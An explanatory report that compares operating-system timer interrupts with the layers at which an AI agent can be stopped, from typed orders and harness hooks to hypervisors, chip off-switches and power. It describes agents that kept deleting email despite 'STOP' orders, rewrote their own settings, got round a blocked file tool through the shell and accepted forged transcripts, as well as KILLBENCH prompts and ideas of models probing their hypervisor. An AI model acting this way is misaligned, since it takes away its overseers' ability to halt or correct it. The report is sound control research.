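# Timer interrupts as a model for stopping AI agents

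## What a timer interrupt guarantees, and what an AI agent is made of

A timer interrupt is a signal from a hardware clock that makes a processor leave the program it is running and execute code from the kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges and decides what else may run. Operating systems for desktops, phones and servers depend on timer interrupts. Because of them, a program stuck in an endless loop slows a modern computer down instead of freezing it.

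An AI agent is a language model plus the software that acts on the model's output by, for example, running commands, editing files or sending messages. People who run agents need to be able to stop them, and closing the laptop is no longer enough. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes three products, released by SpaceXAI, Meta and OpenAI in August and September 2026, that each give an agent its own cloud computer, where it keeps working after the user has left. In this report, an agent's halt channel is the whole path by which an order to stop or pause reaches the agent and takes effect. Operating systems set a high standard for a halt channel, since a kernel can take the processor back even from a program written to prevent it. Whether an agent's halt channel can meet that standard depends on exactly what a timer interrupt guarantees and which part of the agent corresponds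 to the kernel.

### While a program runs, the kernel does not

An operating system manages each running program as a process. Its core, the kernel, is also software, so it does nothing unless a processor is executing its instructions. The textbook chapter *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) explains that while a process has the processor, the operating system is not running and so cannot act. A kernel could in principle emulate the processor and check every instruction, but according to course notes from Harvard this would be very slow, so the processor executes the program's instructions directly, without the kernel checking each one.

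The same notes give the simplest program that exploits the arrangement, `while (true) {}`, which a compiler turns into a two-byte instruction that jumps to itself. A processor that reaches this instruction repeats it for as long as it has power. The kernel could run on a second processor in the same machine, but it would still need a way to get the loop off the first.

Under cooperative scheduling, the kernel relies on each process to hand over the processor. Most processes do so many times a second, because ordinary work such as opening a file or sending a message requires a system call, which transfers control to the kernel. Cooperative systems often add a "yield" call that only transfers control, and an illegal operation such as dividing by zero also returns control to the kernel. The Xerox Alto and early versions of the Macintosh system worked this way, as did Microsoft Windows 3.1 with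 the programs written for it. If a program gets stuck in a loop that makes no system calls and performs no illegal operations, the kernel can't regain control, and the user has to restart the machine.

The other answer is preemption, which means taking the processor from a program without its cooperation. This requires hardware support, which engineers worked out when they first let several people share one computer. In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) wanted every user's program to run at least once every fifth of a second or so, about a human reaction time. Their hardware requirements therefore included a way for the supervisor (their word for the kernel) to interrupt a user's program after a short burst of computation. A simple device that generates an interrupt after a fixed time would be enough. MIT's IBM 7090 had two special modifications, an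 interrupt clock and a mode that protected memory and trapped any attempt by a user's program to start input or output.

The clock is of little use without memory protection, because a program could overwrite the code that the clock brings back. According to Mark Smotherman's history of memory protection, John McCarthy at MIT had already proposed one form of it in the late 1950s as a condition for making time-sharing feasible. Interrupts are older than this use of them. Engineers developed them to handle exceptional events and later applied them to input and output, according to Smotherman's companion history of interrupts. The new 7090 arrived in the spring of 1962, but the IEEE Computer Society's *Fernando Jose Corbató* dates the system's first operation on it to that autumn. The team had gained its early experience on an older machine that lacked the necessary interrupts.

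### One interrupt, step by step

The sequence on a modern processor, which *Mechanism* sets out in detail, has hardly changed in outline.

1. At boot the processor starts in kernel mode, in which it will execute any instruction. The kernel fills in the handler table, a list of memory addresses with one entry for each kind of event, and gives the processor the table's location. The instruction that does this is privileged, meaning that a processor in user mode refuses it.
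2. The kernel arms the timer, for instance to fire every millisecond. That is a privileged operation as well.
3. The kernel picks a process, A, and executes a special return instruction, which loads A's registers, drops the processor into user mode and jumps into A's code. From this moment the kernel is not running.
4. The timer fires. The processor saves A's place in its program and some or all of its registers, switches to kernel mode and jumps to the address in the timer's entry of the handler table. The hardware performs these actions as one indivisible step, so at no point does A's own code run in kernel mode.
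5. The handler runs, and the scheduler, the part of the kernel that shares out processor time, decides whether A should continue.
6. If so, the kernel restores A's registers and returns to it. If another process, B, is due, the kernel stores the rest of A's state in its own records, loads B's and returns into B. If the kernel has decided to end A, it simply never goes back.

A does nothing to cause step 4, because the processor checks for interrupts as part of its own cycle. The University of Manchester's *Atlas Interrupts* describes a machine of the early 1960s whose hardware checked a row of interrupt bits at the start of every instruction, except while it was already handling an interrupt. Harvard's notes contrast an interrupt with an ordinary function call, in which the calling program hands over control voluntarily and can first save whatever it needs. An interrupted process has no chance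 to prepare, so the processor and the kernel must save its state for it. They save enough that the process later continues as if nothing had happened.

Switching between processes takes little time. *Mechanism* cites measurements of roughly 6 microseconds per switch on a 200 MHz computer in 1996, and less than one microsecond on processors of 2 or 3 GHz. With a timer set to one millisecond, even the 1996 machine would spend only about 0.6 percent of its time switching.

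### The guarantee and its five conditions

Suppose the kernel sets the timer at time t₀ and then starts a process. Whatever instructions the process executes, the processor will run kernel code again by t₀ + T, where T is the timer's interval plus the short time needed to finish the current instruction and save the registers.

The guarantee is strong because it holds "for every sequence", so the kernel does not have to inspect the program or predict what it will do. No general procedure can determine even whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. But the guarantee is only that kernel code will run within T. It does not undo anything the process did in the meantime or determine whether the kernel will give the process another turn.

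Five conditions hold the guarantee up.

1. Only privileged code sets the timer. A process that could set it could switch it off or, in Harvard's example, have it go off once a year. Since the kernel and the process are both software, the processor needs at least two modes to tell them apart.
2. Only privileged code masks interrupts. Masking means telling the processor to hold interrupts back, and a process with that power could leave the timer running and never feel it.
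3. The process cannot alter the handler table or the kernel's memory. If it could, the timer would fire punctually and the processor would jump, with full privileges, to code of the process's own.
4. The hardware behaves as its specification describes. It nearly always does, although firmware or a hypervisor beneath the kernel can delay an interrupt.
5. The kernel acts. A handler that crashes, or a scheduler that always returns to the same process, has regained control and made no use of it.

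Kernels often mask interrupts themselves. An interrupt handler that can itself be interrupted is very hard to write correctly, so processors usually disable interrupts while a handler runs, as course notes from the University of Virginia explain. This leaves the guarantee intact, because the kernel already has the processor at such moments. However, if a faulty kernel hangs with interrupts masked, the ordinary timer cannot interrupt it. Hardware designers therefore provide a non-maskable interrupt, which the processor delivers even while the kernel is masking ordinary ones. Machines use it to report serious hardware errors and to detect a hung kernel.

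A process cannot mask the timer interrupt, but the kernel can. People sometimes call the timer interrupt non-maskable because processes cannot mask it, but even the kernel cannot ordinarily block a true non-maskable interrupt. Anyone who describes an agent's stop button as "non-maskable" should therefore specify who cannot mask it.

Unix-like systems make the same distinction in the signals that the kernel delivers to processes. The University of Virginia's notes describe a terminate signal, for which a program may install a handler, for example to save work, and a kill signal, which no program can handle and always ends the process. Programs can also block many signals temporarily. The terminate signal resembles an in-band stop for an AI agent, which is an order given as text that the model may or may not follow. The kill signal resembles an out-of-band stop, which something outside the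 model carries out regardless of what the model outputs.

### Anderson's criteria

The first time-sharing systems protected their users mainly from one another's mistakes. Ten years later, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson argued for designing against a malicious user, someone with legitimate access to the computer who writes programs to seize control of it. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs. It had to meet three requirements, now known as the reference-monitor criteria: no program can bypass it, no program can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to confirm by analysis and testing that it is correct. The third was the hardest to meet. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, much of it fully privileged code, and Anderson's panel saw no practical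 way to validate that much code.

A timer interrupt does well on the tests for a reference monitor, though it isn't one because it doesn't check accesses. The processor checks for the interrupt whatever the program does, and privileged mode prevents the program from changing the timer's settings. The path from clock to handler is short enough to study, though the kernel behind the handler is usually too large. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the seL4 kernel as evidence that a real kernel can meet even the verifiability requirement.

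### The parts of an agent

The central part of an agent is the model, a neural network that produces text. Li and colleagues describe it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and returns a probability for each possible next token. It keeps no state between calls and has no side effects, so other software carries out all of the agent's actions.

That software is the harness, a conventional program that runs the model in a loop. Hunt and colleagues describe one turn of the loop. The harness sends the model the history and prompts it to choose the next operations. The model replies with text that may include a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the history and sends the longer history back. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model's first reply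 might call the shell with a command that runs the test. The harness runs the command and adds the error message to the history, and the model's next reply might call a tool to edit a file. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

An agent also has tools, permissions and stored state. Its tools include a shell, a file editor, a browser and connections to remote services. By default, it acts with the full authority of the person who started it. The title of *Ring-0 by Default* refers to this, since ring 0 is the most privileged mode of common processors. Approval prompts and sandboxes can narrow the agent's authority from outside. The stored state is the history, plus the notes, settings and schedules that later sessions load.

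A harness can also start sub-agents, each with its own loop. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that in all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could.

### Which part corresponds to which

Researchers who compare agents with operating systems disagree about which parts correspond. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) treats the model as the processor, the agent framework as the operating system and tool calls as system calls. It also quotes Andrej Karpathy's 2023 remark that language models are the kernel process of a new operating system. Pirch and colleagues (2026) treat the model as an untrusted user in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Hunt and colleagues compare a whole agent to a thread, which is a single line of execution that a scheduler starts and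 suspends, and they compare the agent's turn to the thread's slice of processor time. *Quine* (2026) runs each agent as a native process of a Unix-like system and examines where the idea of a process stops being expressive enough.

For the purpose of stopping an agent, the model belongs on the process side, along with anything else that might carry on when it should stop. The kernel side can contain only what keeps working whatever the model outputs. This rules out Karpathy's assignment, because a model that is the kernel has nothing above it to interrupt it. Treating the model as the processor is less of a problem, since the harness remains the kernel. But it treats the model as neutral machinery that executes what it receives, and in the cases that matter most here, the model's own choices may be the trouble.

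| Operating system | Nearest counterpart in an agent | How well the pair holds |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The model's successive outputs, with the commands and sub-agents that the harness starts because of them | Fairly well, though a process is one object that the kernel can name and end, and an agent's activity is often several |
| Kernel | The harness | Doubtful: no processor mode separates the harness from the commands it runs for the model |
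| Timer | A time or step limit that the harness, or something outside it, enforces | Doubtful: engineers can build one, but it often takes effect only between tool calls |
| Mask | Anything the agent can do that delays or disables a stop, such as editing the harness's settings | Doubtful: no privileged instruction exists whose use the hardware could refuse |
| Saved state | The history, together with notes and files | Doubtful: the model reads its history afresh, where a processor restores registers exactly |

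The analogy depends mostly on comparing the harness to a kernel. The processor enforces a boundary between a kernel and its processes, so a process cannot write to the kernel's handler table. Pirch and colleagues observe that many personal-assistant agents have no such boundary, because the model, the core of the harness, the tools, the memory and the file access all operate in one trust domain. The model only produces text, so it cannot access the harness directly. But a shell command that the harness runs at the model's request can, because it usually runs under the same user account as the harness and can open the same files. When Li and colleagues switched three coding agents to their most permissive mode, each agent was able to rewrite its own settings file in five out of five runs. The experiment showed that the files were writable but did not test whether the harness would adopt the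 changes.

Some harnesses have hooks, pieces of code that run before a tool call and can refuse it, which are close to a handler table. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks, and they judge hooks to be among only 11 that carry over with essentially the same meaning. They also find that rules written into the model's instructions meet none of Anderson's criteria, while hooks resist bypass and tampering and are partly verifiable.

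The same paper's experiments qualify those good marks. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the assigned folder, but a shell command could still write there. When a real model controlled the agent, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but a scripted test found the same gap, so it does not depend on the model's choices. A hook deserves those marks only if it covers every tool and is stored where the agent cannot edit it.

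A kernel needs a timer because it is not running while a process is. A harness can usually keep running while the model computes its reply on other hardware, so it can count the seconds and give up waiting. When an agent has no way to be stopped, the reason is usually that nobody has built one, and seldom that the harness lacks the chance to act. Li and colleagues found no counterpart in agents to preemption, the time slice or a watchdog that notices a hung program. The nearest thing to a hardware interrupt is the user's cancel key, which can take effect in the middle of an operation. These verdicts should be treated with some caution, since the paper reached most of its 116 by reading documentation and reasoning about design, and "missing" means only that the search found nothing.

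Even when a harness accepts interruptions, the bound on T can be loose. In Hunt and colleagues' system, a notification that arrives during an agent's turn ends the turn only after the running tool calls have finished, so T is as long as the longest tool call. When one agent calls another as a tool, which is a common design, a child agent that runs for an hour blocks its parent for an hour. This is closer to cooperative scheduling than to preemption, because a tool call that never returns prevents the interruption, like the loop that never makes a system call.

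A deadline also needs a clock that the agent cannot set. A false date that Li and colleagues planted in a note changed no decisions in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A time limit that the model is supposed to observe for itself has this problem, which the harness can avoid by measuring the limit on its host's clock.

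Masking has no exact equivalent in an agent, so the table lists only its effects. An agent effectively masks a stop if it rewrites the settings that define it, and delays a stop, perhaps unintentionally, if it starts a very long tool call. Li and colleagues describe a subtler route, in which the harness reports an interruption to the model as text and leaves the model to deal with the aftermath. The model is then part of the interrupt handler, and other text in its history can induce it to ignore the interruption.

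A processor restores the registers and stack of an interrupted process bit for bit. An agent's harness gives the model the whole history again, and the model, as Hunt and colleagues put it, reads that history and interprets it anew, so its next step may differ from the one it would have taken without the pause. The history is also only as trustworthy as the file that holds it. In Li and colleagues' tests of three coding agents, each agent resumed a session and accepted a forged record in the saved transcript as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. An interruption leaves no trace in a resumed process's registers, but an agent's history may show that someone stopped it, or even, beforehand, that someone is about to.

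## Choosing where to place the stop: prompt, harness, process, hypervisor or chip

An order to stop an agent can take effect at several levels. From highest to lowest, these are the text the model reads, the software that serves the model, the harness, the operating-system process, the virtual machine, the chip and the power supply. A stop at a lower level is usually harder for the agent to interfere with, but it also shuts down more unrelated work.

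### Stop orders in the text

Anyone who can send an agent a message can tell it to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried this with OpenClaw, an agent program that ran on her own Mac mini and had access to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes the screenshot she posted. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. Her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older history with a summary so that the rest fits in the model's input. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

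Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

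Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. All the accounts rest on Yue's own posts, which don't explain why her typed orders failed. The model may have read the orders and carried on, or the software may have held them back until the agent finished its turn. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model reading anything. Yue had tried the workflow for weeks on a small test inbox, where the agent followed her instruction, but that trial could not show what would happen once the history grew long enough for compaction.

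Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured how often a model carries on after reading a stop order. In their benchmark, KILLBENCH, a website operator tries to halt somebody else's malicious agent using only text on the site, with no access to the agent's process, harness or model. The benchmark covers eight kinds of harmful task, including collecting personal data and scanning a site for weaknesses. It has 550 attack prompts, made by rewriting 55 direct requests in ten ways that tend to get past a model's refusals. The researchers put the stop text on the second page that an agent opened, so every agent that had not already refused the task received it. On a real website some agents would never open the right page, so the measured halt rates are upper bounds.

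The score leaves out runs in which the model refused before it reached the text. If K is the share of all runs that halted as soon as the agent reached the text, and R is the share that ended in an earlier refusal, the score is K / (1 − R). The researchers tried four texts and also tested how each affected agents doing harmless work.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents that halted (mean score) | Harmless tasks that agents still completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
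|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Text found by an automated search, meant to persuade the model that its task is illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice citing computer-crime laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String optimised against another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The text from the automated search halted 98 percent of the agents that ran on Grok-4.3 and could see images. Averaged over all four texts, the score was 46.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 8.9 percent for Gemma4. The two best texts scored only 16.4 and 7.7 percent against agents whose system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the agent) told them to ignore stop signals in web pages. Such a prompt works much like an interrupt mask on a processor, and the attacker can write one. Each figure comes from a single run of the benchmark,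 and developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

Some stop texts worked even on a model whose safety training had been removed. The handwritten command halted it in 36 percent of runs and the text from the automated search in 39 percent, but the legal notice almost never did. Lee and colleagues suggest that the modification changed how the model responded to users' requests but not its tendency to obey text in its surroundings. Criminals can exploit the same tendency to redirect an agent, so developers have good reason to train it away, which would also make these stop texts ineffective.

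Li and colleagues graded eleven representative defences against Anderson's criteria, and their results show why better wording would not repair an in-band stop. Rules in the system prompt fail on bypass because the model may not follow them, on tampering because untrusted text in the same input can override them, and on verification because their effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can check in advance. Training a model to rank instructions by their source earns a partial mark on bypass and fails the other two criteria. All seven defences outside the model pass on bypass and tampering, and three of them, including a sandbox around the whole agent, also pass on verification.

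The audit is part of a larger comparison, for which Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks rather than research on agents, so that the list would include protections that agents lack altogether. They judged 65 to be missing and another 26 to be "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its enforcement depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route bypasses. They consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system looks protected. They then tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments. Sixteen results matched the verdicts, seven made them more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded.

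A typed stop order closely fits the description of a degraded mechanism. It is still useful because a cooperative agent can finish or undo a half-completed step before it halts, much as a program can save its work when it receives a terminate signal. But the operator needs another way to stop an agent that doesn't comply.

### Preempting the model

The model itself is easy to preempt because it produces each token in a separate forward pass, a single run of the input through the network. *Agent.xpu* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of producing a reply. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token. In decode, it produces the rest one at a time, each from all the text so far. After each pass, the serving software adds the new token to the text and starts the next pass. If the software doesn't start another pass, the reply ends there.

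The serving software gets control back after each forward pass without a timer, because a pass is a sequence of arithmetic operations whose length depends on the size of the model and the amount of text, and hardly at all on what the text says. A model has no equivalent of `while (true) {}` within a pass. It can write an endless reply only if the software keeps asking for the next token. It also can't keep control by masking an interrupt, because no token it produces can make the current pass longer or start another one.

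The bound on T at this site is one pass, which takes 20 milliseconds for a model that writes 50 tokens a second. Prefill on a very long prompt takes longer, but serving software can split it into chunks and regain control between them. A server computes replies for many customers in the same pass, and it can drop one reply without dropping the others.

Stopping the model does not stop commands the agent has already issued. If the agent has started a script that deletes files, the script can keep running without further output from the model. Often the user controls only the harness, while the model's provider controls the software that serves the model. The user can close the connection and ignore any further output, but only the provider can refuse the agent's next request whichever machine sends it.

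The processor that runs the serving software, known as the host, leaves the arithmetic to a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip. It sends the GPU a series of jobs and carries on while the GPU works through them. GPU programmers call these jobs "kernels", but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. An interrupt on the host makes the host run different code but does not interrupt the GPU, where a job already under way may run to its end.

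Wei and colleagues met this problem on laptop chips that run a small model for background tasks and urgent requests at once. They found that such chips lack hardware and software support for fine-grained preemption. Their scheduler therefore preempts between jobs, so an urgent request waits for the current job to finish and then runs before the rest. On an Intel laptop chip with a model of about 3 billion parameters, urgent requests finished 4.6 times faster than with existing software. The method bounds T by the longest single job, so dividing the work into smaller jobs tightens the bound.

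Some data-centre chips can save the state of a job partway through. A driver can also put a time limit on the GPU. By default, Windows resets a GPU that has not responded for about two seconds, which unfreezes the screen but destroys the work in progress. Machines used only for computation often run without such a limit, because some legitimate jobs take much longer.

For most agents, the leftover GPU work is harmless. It runs for a few more milliseconds and produces a token, which has no effect until the harness acts on it, so an operator who can block the harness can let the GPU finish. But if an agent uses a GPU as a tool, for example to train another model or guess passwords, its code can include a job that never ends. The operator then needs a way to reset the chip as well as a way to stop the host program.

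### The harness, the process and the virtual machine

The harness is the highest layer where an out-of-band stop can prevent an action. Before each tool call, the harness can check whether someone has ordered a stop and, if so, refuse the call. The stop can be precise enough to halt one agent out of many, or to block payments while still allowing reading. Whoever runs the harness controls the stop. It takes effect at the next tool call, unless the harness can also interrupt a call that is already running.

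Like any hook, this check protects only the routes it covers, and it misses commands the agent left running in the background. Li and colleagues found that even a harness's own function for stopping a task can report success while the process keeps running.

The operating system can end the process whether or not the harness responds. In *Quine*, a program of about 3,100 lines holds the conversation and manages the commands it starts. Each agent is an ordinary process, so an administrator can suspend, kill or limit it with the standard tools that work on any other program, and the harness needs no stop feature of its own.

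A kill signal usually takes effect within milliseconds. In Yue's case, nearly all the delay came before she sent the signal, because she spent about three minutes typing and then had to reach the machine. A way to send the same signal remotely would have helped her more than a faster signal.

The processes that a process-level stop names cannot bypass it, but the stop misses any others. Whether an agent can tamper with the stop depends on user accounts. If the program behind the stop button runs under the same account as the agent, a shell command from the agent can kill that program first. A separate account prevents this unless the agent has administrator rights. The code that delivers the signal is short, but a typical kernel is too large for anyone to verify as a whole.

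If an agent runs in a virtual machine, it can be stopped without identifying its individual processes. A hypervisor is software that runs one or more complete operating systems on a single computer, each in its own virtual machine, and it has more privilege than any of their kernels. When the hypervisor pauses a virtual machine, every process inside stops, including any the agent started under misleading names. The pause works even if the agent has administrator rights inside the machine. A rented cloud computer is usually a virtual machine, so its provider can already pause it.

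Pausing the virtual machine does not stop anything outside it, such as a job that the agent started on another service or a copy of the agent on another computer. An ordinary hypervisor also takes turns with its guests on the same processor, which matters if a guest is capable enough to study the hypervisor.

### Guillotine: putting the stop on different silicon

AI companies are building emergency brakes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer for containing such a system, but the design has no prototype or measurements.

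The design starts from a weakness of ordinary hypervisors. When a hypervisor and its guest share a processor, both leave traces in its caches and in the circuits that predict the next instruction. A guest can sometimes time its own operations to work out what the hypervisor has been doing. A hostile model could use this to look for flaws in the software that confines it.

Guillotine therefore divides the processor cores, the units that execute instructions, into two groups. Hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor, and once the system has started, model cores run only the model's code. Each group has its own memory and caches. No wiring leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. In the other direction, private control buses (sets of wires that only the hypervisor cores can use) give a hypervisor core these powers over a model core:

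- pausing everything that the core is doing;
- reading and changing the registers and memory of a paused core;
- setting watchpoints on chosen parts of the model's code or memory;
- locking the memory settings so that the model cannot add or alter executable code;
- erasing the caches and similar structures, where a model might hide information;
- running the core one instruction at a time, letting it resume, or powering it down.

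A hypervisor core pauses a model core by making it run nothing at all, so the pause does not depend on the timer interrupt, interrupt masks or a handler table. Software on the model core, which may include its own operating system, handles timer interrupts and errors such as division by zero without help from the hypervisor. Even if the model controlled every interrupt setting on its own cores, a hypervisor core could still pause them.

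The model cannot use a network, a disk or a GPU directly. Instead, a model core writes a request into a small area of shared memory and sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core reads the request, carries it out if it is acceptable, puts the result in the shared memory and sends an interrupt back. A hostile model could try to keep the hypervisor too busy to act by flooding it with requests, so the interrupt hardware on the hypervisor's side limits how many interrupts it accepts.

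The design has six isolation levels:

1. Standard: the model works normally, with the hypervisor checking everything that goes in and out.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. Severed: the model loses all contact with devices, but its cores keep their power so that investigators can examine its memory.
4. Offline: all the cores lose power, including the hypervisor's, and switches disconnect the network and power cables in a way that people can reverse.
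5. Decapitation: the same, except that the system damages the cables, and someone has to replace them by hand.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment around them.

The hypervisor software can move the system to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Administrators can vote to move it in either direction, and a missed heartbeat signal takes it offline.

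In theory, Guillotine does well against Anderson's criteria. Every request to a device passes through a hypervisor core, and the model has no physical path to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can also be unusually small, because it need not schedule guests or emulate devices for them. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove it correct, as others have done for the seL4 kernel. Guillotine requires new processors and regular hardware inspections, and it costs more to run.

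The design also assumes that the dangerous activity happens inside the isolated machine or passes through its ports. An agent's model may run in one data centre while its commands run on a user's laptop. Disconnecting the model would prevent new commands, but a script already running on the laptop would continue. To stop both, an operator would have to put the agent's tools behind the same hypervisor or give the laptop its own stop.

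### Switches inside AI chips

A stop can also sit in the chips that do the arithmetic. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right, and performs it only while it has permission. The permission is a lease, so it expires unless someone renews it.

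1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key. An old licence is useless, because the block will not use the same number again.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuit and, if the licence is valid, adds to its allowance.
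5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero the block stops working, and the chip's results become faulty.

Petrie chose a lease because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline. With a lease, a chip that loses contact eventually stops.

Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. The large number of blocks is the main defence, because someone who wants to use a locked chip has to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more.

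The design works better against that adversary, a person with stolen or diverted chips, than against a misbehaving agent. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt legitimate work. An authoriser who refuses to renew a licence may therefore wait days for the chip to stop. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but then a brief network failure could shut down a data centre. The switch also stops the whole chip, including the work of every customer using it. Someone who steals the signing keys can defeat the switch entirely, and destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently.

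Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, can provide the same kind of lock sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing chips could support licences within a year if they had three common security features, and the H100 appears to have them. An attacker with physical access to the chip and expensive equipment could still get around a firmware lock.

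Nobody has built an embedded off-switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware by how close each is to use. It puts embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that this class of mechanism would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the new chips would take about 4 more years to spread. On that estimate, a programme that started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The ratings come from published literature, not tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

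Some parts of the idea already exist. Under the name Intel On Demand, Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari compares this with a proposal to cut a GPU without a valid licence to 1 percent of its performance. The survey rates a much simpler measure, suspending a customer's cloud account, as ready now. Suspension doesn't affect chips that the customer owns.

Slowing a chip down is an alternative to switching it off. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that a complete shutdown suits only a threat that is certain and severe. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 with on-chip memory controls that software cannot see or change. Shrinking the main shared cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by 80 percent on prefill (processing the prompt), and making the cache respond eight times more slowly did the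 same to decode (generating the reply). Each change left the other phase almost untouched, so slowing both phases would require both controls. The circuits need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells), a negligible number for a GPU. Performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or about a tenth of a millisecond at most.

Throttling an agent by 80 percent makes its work take five times as long. That would give a person more time to find out what the agent is doing, but it would not prevent an action that needs only a few tokens, such as a short command that deletes a mailbox. Throttling is therefore better suited to long tasks whose danger depends on speed than to stopping one harmful act.

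### Precise and blunt stops

The last site is the power supply. Cutting it halts every chip it feeds, if the operator also disconnects the backup power. An agent can interfere only if it controls the building's systems or persuades a person to help. The mechanism is simple enough for an electrician to inspect, but cutting the power also stops everything else in the room.

| Site | What stops | How soon | Who controls it | What may keep running | Anderson's criteria |
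|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The agent, if the model complies | When the model next reads its input, or never | Anyone who can write to the agent | Everything | Fails all three |
| Serving software | The model's output | About one token | Model provider | Commands already started | Resists the model; too large to verify fully |
| Harness | Further tool calls | Up to one tool call | Whoever runs the agent | Background commands | Good only if it covers every tool and the agent cannot edit it |
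| Process | The processes named | Milliseconds | Owner of the computer | Other processes, remote jobs | Good if the agent lacks administrator rights; kernel too large to verify |
| Virtual machine | Everything inside it | Usually within a second or so | Cloud provider or owner | Remote jobs, copies elsewhere | Good, if the hypervisor is sound |
| Guillotine | The model cores and their access to devices | Not measured | Administrators of the site | Effects already outside | Good on paper; not built |
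| Licensed chip | The whole chip | Possibly days | Holder of the signing keys | Other chips, remote jobs | Good on paper; not built |
| Power | Everything on the circuit | Seconds, if backup power is off too | Data-centre operator | Copies and jobs elsewhere | Good, if the agent cannot reach the controls |

US legislators have recently proposed requiring "AI kill switches", a term that could cover the stops in almost any row of the table. In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji set out the choices for policymakers in *AI Kill Switches*, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They describe each possible stop by its level in the technology, its owner and its action. The owner is whoever has technical control of the switch, who may not be the company that developed the model.

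Every level has both precise and blunt actions, so a lower site does not always mean a blunter stop. On the network, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Blunter actions tend to do more collateral damage.

The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking the criminal's address, access to the model, harness or chip could be enough. If an agent has escaped from its container without the operator noticing, the response may need several broader stops and more coordination. In both cases the person giving the order has to know where the incident comes from, what action would end it with the least disruption, who owns the switch and how to check that the stop worked.

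To stop an agent precisely, an operator therefore has to know which process to stop, or that the agent has no address other than the one being blocked. A capable agent can make both hard to find out, and in an emergency there may be no time to look. Yue killed every process on her Mac mini without separating the agent's from the rest, which does little harm on a personal computer. Doing the same on a GPU that serves thousands of customers would halt all of their work, so the operator might hesitate.

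An operator who expects both situations needs at least two stops. The harness can provide the precise stop for everyday use. The blunt stop should sit at a lower level and share no account, settings or software with the harness, so that an agent can't disable both by disabling the first. If the tools run in a virtual machine that contains nothing else, the blunt stop can pause that machine without harming other work. When the model, the harness and the tools run on computers owned by three different companies, each company can stop only its own part.

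## Checking that the machine underneath keeps the guarantee

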